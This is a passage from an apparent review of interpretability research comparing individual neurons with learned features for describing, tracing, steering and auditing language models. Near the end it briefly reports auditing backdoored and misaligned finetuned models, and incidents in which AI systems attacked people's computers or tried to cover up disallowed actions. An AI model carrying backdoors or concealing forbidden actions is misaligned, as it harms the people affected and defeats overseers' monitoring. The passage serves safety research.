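Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the descriptions. A neuron could have several distinct computational roles, or "modes", but most had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

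Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easiest of the tests, and a description that is much too broad can pass it.

The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues remove a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a simulator has predicted from the description alone. Where the neuron is strongly active, this repairs 73% of the repairable damage. The simulator must get both the timing and the strength of the activations roughly right. Its mistakes count according to how much they worsen the model's predictions, whereas a correlation penalizes errors whether or not they affect the output.

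Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would rarely be enough for that. But the text needs to contain only one of the things that activate a neuron, so the test cannot show that the description is complete.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the weak activations, where descriptions tend to fail, contribute little to the model's average performance, though it doesn't by itself make the strong ones any easier to describe.

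The 95% is hard to reconcile with the detection score of 0.53 for Llama's neurons, since in both tests a model has to separate activating text from other text. Weak activations probably don't explain the gap, because the top-32 rule had already excluded most of them. A Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, so the average neuron makes the top 32 on only about one token in 450. The rule compares neurons with one another, though, so a neuron with generally large activations can still qualify when its activation is weak by its own standards. The other possible explanations are the agents, which could run experiments while the earlier explainer had a single try, the treatment of polarities, and the model itself. These results cover only neurons, so the same agents and tests would have to be applied to dictionary features from Qwen to show which are easier to describe.

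### Objections to the Goodfire results

The choice of model may have made the neurons easier to describe. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary "dense" MLPs, and that the difference grows as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, however, reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar.

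inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, offers a reason why experts' neurons might look clean. They respond to few distinct tokens, but only if one measures them on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models thus comes from the sorting. The check did not include Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert it goes to, so the same may not hold there.

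The main part of that study tests sparsity in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. As models grow, the share of neurons kept falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number kept rises, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the other three dense families, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to 6 in Qwen3.

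Goodfire's 7.8% figure looks less impressive when all active neurons are counted. It represents 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but the model also has a "shared expert" that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

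This affects how useful a complete set of descriptions would be, but it doesn't bear directly on whether a given neuron has a short, accurate description. Someone trying to account for everything a large Gemma model does on one token would have to read hundreds of thousands of labels, however good each one was. Explaining one behavior could take far fewer labels.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different worry, which is that neurons may look simple because the texts are ordinary. Interpretability is supposed to help with behavior that nobody expected, so the post asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to make models malfunction, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple standard: an explanation should tell a reader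 more than the prompt alone would.

The post reports no experiment, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies equally to learned features. In Paulo and colleagues' larger Gemma dictionary, 15% of the features were never active on 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. The active features were about equally easy to describe on both corpora, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. Both are ordinary text, though, so this may not hold for jailbreaks or gibberish.

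## Do neurons explain and steer a model as well as learned features?

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a person needs good labels for its units, and also needs to know which units produced the answer and how they affected one another. Anthropic built its main tool for this around learned features. Its researchers also tried neurons and found them much worse.

### Anthropic's circuits of learned features

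Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum of contributions from all the layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

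Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. For any prompt, the researchers can then draw a graph of the active features, with weighted edges showing their effects on later features and on the output.

They compared CLTs with ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, and with "thresholded" neurons. Because strong neuron activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, they set every neuron activation below a cutoff to zero. They measured reconstruction error, the number of active units per token and interpretability, using two automated measures for the last. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons, whatever the cutoff.

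The largest CLT for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When this CLT replaced the MLPs, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same about half the time on a test that excluded easy tokens.

Cross-layer features also simplify the graphs, because one can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. On one example prompt, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the CLT graph traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms, which represent what the features fail to reconstruct.

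The cutoff puts neurons at a disadvantage, though. Untouched neurons reproduce the MLP exactly, so all of their error in this test comes from zeroing the weak ones. The method fairly tests whether a few readable neurons can replace a whole MLP on arbitrary text, but it doesn't show how good a circuit one gets by keeping every activation and finding the neurons that matter most to one output. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never reported this simpler comparison, in which neurons replace CLT features and the tracing method stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues do acknowledge that neurons could replace CLT features in the rest of their pipeline and "still produce useful insights".

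A CLT can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's own. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph does not show this. The team perturbed the CLT-based model and the real model in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers.

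### Measuring a circuit

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits. Their measure starts from a task score $m$. For a sentence beginning "The parents", $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. To test a circuit $C$, they fix every unit outside it at its average activation over the dataset, which they call mean ablation, and run the model. Faithfulness is then

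$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

where $M$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test sentences. For completeness, they ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and put the resulting score in place of $m(C,x)$. Despite the name, the ideal completeness is 0.

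Suppose the full model favors the correct verb by 4.0 logits on average, and the fully ablated model by 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / 3.5, or about 0.06. A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness when other neurons can do the same job.

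### Two changes that closed the gap

Earlier research on circuits used the MLP's output vector as its neuron baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately before the down projection, but none acts on each output coordinate, so the architecture does little to encourage concepts to line up with those coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspect that this difference is why circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Much of the SAEs' apparent lead in such tests therefore came from comparing them with output coordinates instead of neurons.

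The other change concerns attribution, which estimates how much each unit matters so that the researcher can keep the top $k$. The usual method is integrated gradients (IG). In the version used here, it compares the original sentence with an altered one, such as "The parent" for "The parents". It moves a neuron's activation $v$ in $n$ steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original, and measures the slope of $m$ at each step. The neuron's score is the average slope times the total change $\Delta v$:

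$$\text{IG}(v) \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v^{(i)}}$$

With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. RelP (relevance patching), which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as another group, takes one pass. It treats as constants the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the $\sigma(x)$ inside SiLU, and computes one gradient through this simplified model:

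$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m(M_{\text{simplified}},\,x)}{\partial v}$$

The simplified model still contains one kind of product, between the two factors of each gated neuron. With a single input $x$, the activation has the form $s\,(ax)(bx)$, and multiplying its derivative by $x$ gives $2sabx^2$, which is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the scores don't double every time a path goes through an MLP. The team uses the simplified model only to rank the neurons and tests the resulting circuits on the real model.

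### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

The main test asks whether a model picks the verb form that agrees with the subject. It has four subtasks:

| Subtask | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
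| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each subtask, Arora and colleagues chose the units on 300 training pairs and tested the circuit on 40 held-out pairs. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE circuit could also include the reconstruction error as a unit if its attribution score was high enough.

With IG, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It improved circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and did not improve circuits from SAEs on the residual stream. The 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the candidates, since a neuron counts separately at every token position and each token adds another 458,752 candidates.

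Neurons also did well when the team chose units without using altered sentences, which matters because most real text has no matching altered version. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and were competitive with circuits from Gemma Scope SAEs. The result therefore holds for more than one model and set of SAEs, though the Gemma experiments used the same four subtasks.

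This task is easy for a small circuit because all the sentences in a subtask follow one template. The average activations already contain much of what the model needs to continue such a sentence, so the 200 neurons mainly have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The averages can't fully explain the neurons' performance, because neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the team set ablated units to zero, in the version without altered sentences. But Anthropic's replacement model has to reproduce everything the MLPs do on arbitrary text, and neurons could easily do worse than learned features at that while matching them on this task.

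The comparison also includes only SAE features and leaves out CLT features, which did best in Anthropic's tests. And a list of neurons doesn't show how they interact. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic had used a CLT to trace how a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to infer Texas from Dallas and Austin from Texas, without writing down the middle step. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question. They removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit and kept the 257 others to which RelP attributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. Using Transluce's 2024 descriptions, they selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital",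 "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Anthropic's study, which used a different model.

To check the labels, the team steered each group, multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and each change fit the group's label. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. One neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079 in its negative polarity, mattered throughout a set of 50 such questions. In most of them, steering it alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

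So a single neuron can have a large effect that its description helps to predict. The evidence that neurons match CLT features is weaker. The researchers knew which groups Anthropic had found, and with 257 neurons to search, they had many chances to find 23 that fit. They steered the 23 but did not report whether these could produce the answer without the other 234. They could also choose a steering strength between −4 and 4, which made it easier to get the expected change. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the descriptions need to improve.

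### When the description misses the neuron's job

Their experiment on arithmetic shows the problem with the descriptions. They gave Llama all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution score depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. L21/N10677, in its negative polarity, matters almost only when the sum ends in 1. A random sum ending in 1 gives the neuron a higher attribution score than another random sum 99.9% of the time. As a check, the team looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3 or 7, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none.

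Neuron L21/N10677 follows a very clear pattern, but Transluce's description of it is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, which responds to sums ending in 7, has a description about years, though both examples in the description end in 7. The pipeline generated these descriptions from web pages and chats, where the excerpts that most activate a neuron may have little to do with addition.

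Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, more generally, that descriptions written from the texts that activate a unit often failed to capture how steering with that unit changed the model's output. Descriptions based on the tokens that the unit promotes captured this effect better, and combining the two kinds did best on tests of both inputs and outputs.

The "John" neuron, L28/N2760, is a good example of why it helps to look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, the password cracker and the Gospel author, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap point out that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron always adds the reverse of its fixed vector. Someone who read the vector without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

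Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, then measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found it in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Rarely adding two concepts at once is a weaker property than monosemanticity, since a neuron with this property could still add one concept in a legal contract and an unrelated one in a recipe. The weaker property may be enough for explaining a circuit on a single prompt, where the reader only needs to know what the neuron contributes on that prompt. It is less helpful for someone who wants to use a neuron to flag a concept across millions of documents.

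They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers could therefore group neurons from different layers that add the same thing, which might give neurons some of the advantage of cross-layer features. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This weakens one of the traditional arguments against studying neurons, because a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

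### Detecting, steering and auditing

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap put neurons to practical use. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by their top exemplars, descriptions and what they add to the output. The method needs no labeled examples or training.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Arora and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which supervised methods also often outperformed sparse dictionaries, so this result doesn't show that neurons are worse than dictionary features. A classifier is probably the better choice for someone who has labels, but neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples of the behavior yet.

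Shone and Dunlap steered a model by adding a neuron's output vector to the model's activations. This changed the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons may be better suited to steering than to detection. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it doesn't matter for steering if the neuron also responds to unrelated texts.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison is straightforward because finetuning normally leaves every neuron in its place, whereas a dictionary might need refitting.

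They also used neurons to investigate "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped show how. This finding is useful to a safety team even if nobody can describe most of the model's other neurons.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward work of this kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted toward research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

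One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. CLTs had their clearest lead over neurons in how fully they could reproduce what an MLP does, which matters less for monitoring a model or investigating an incident.
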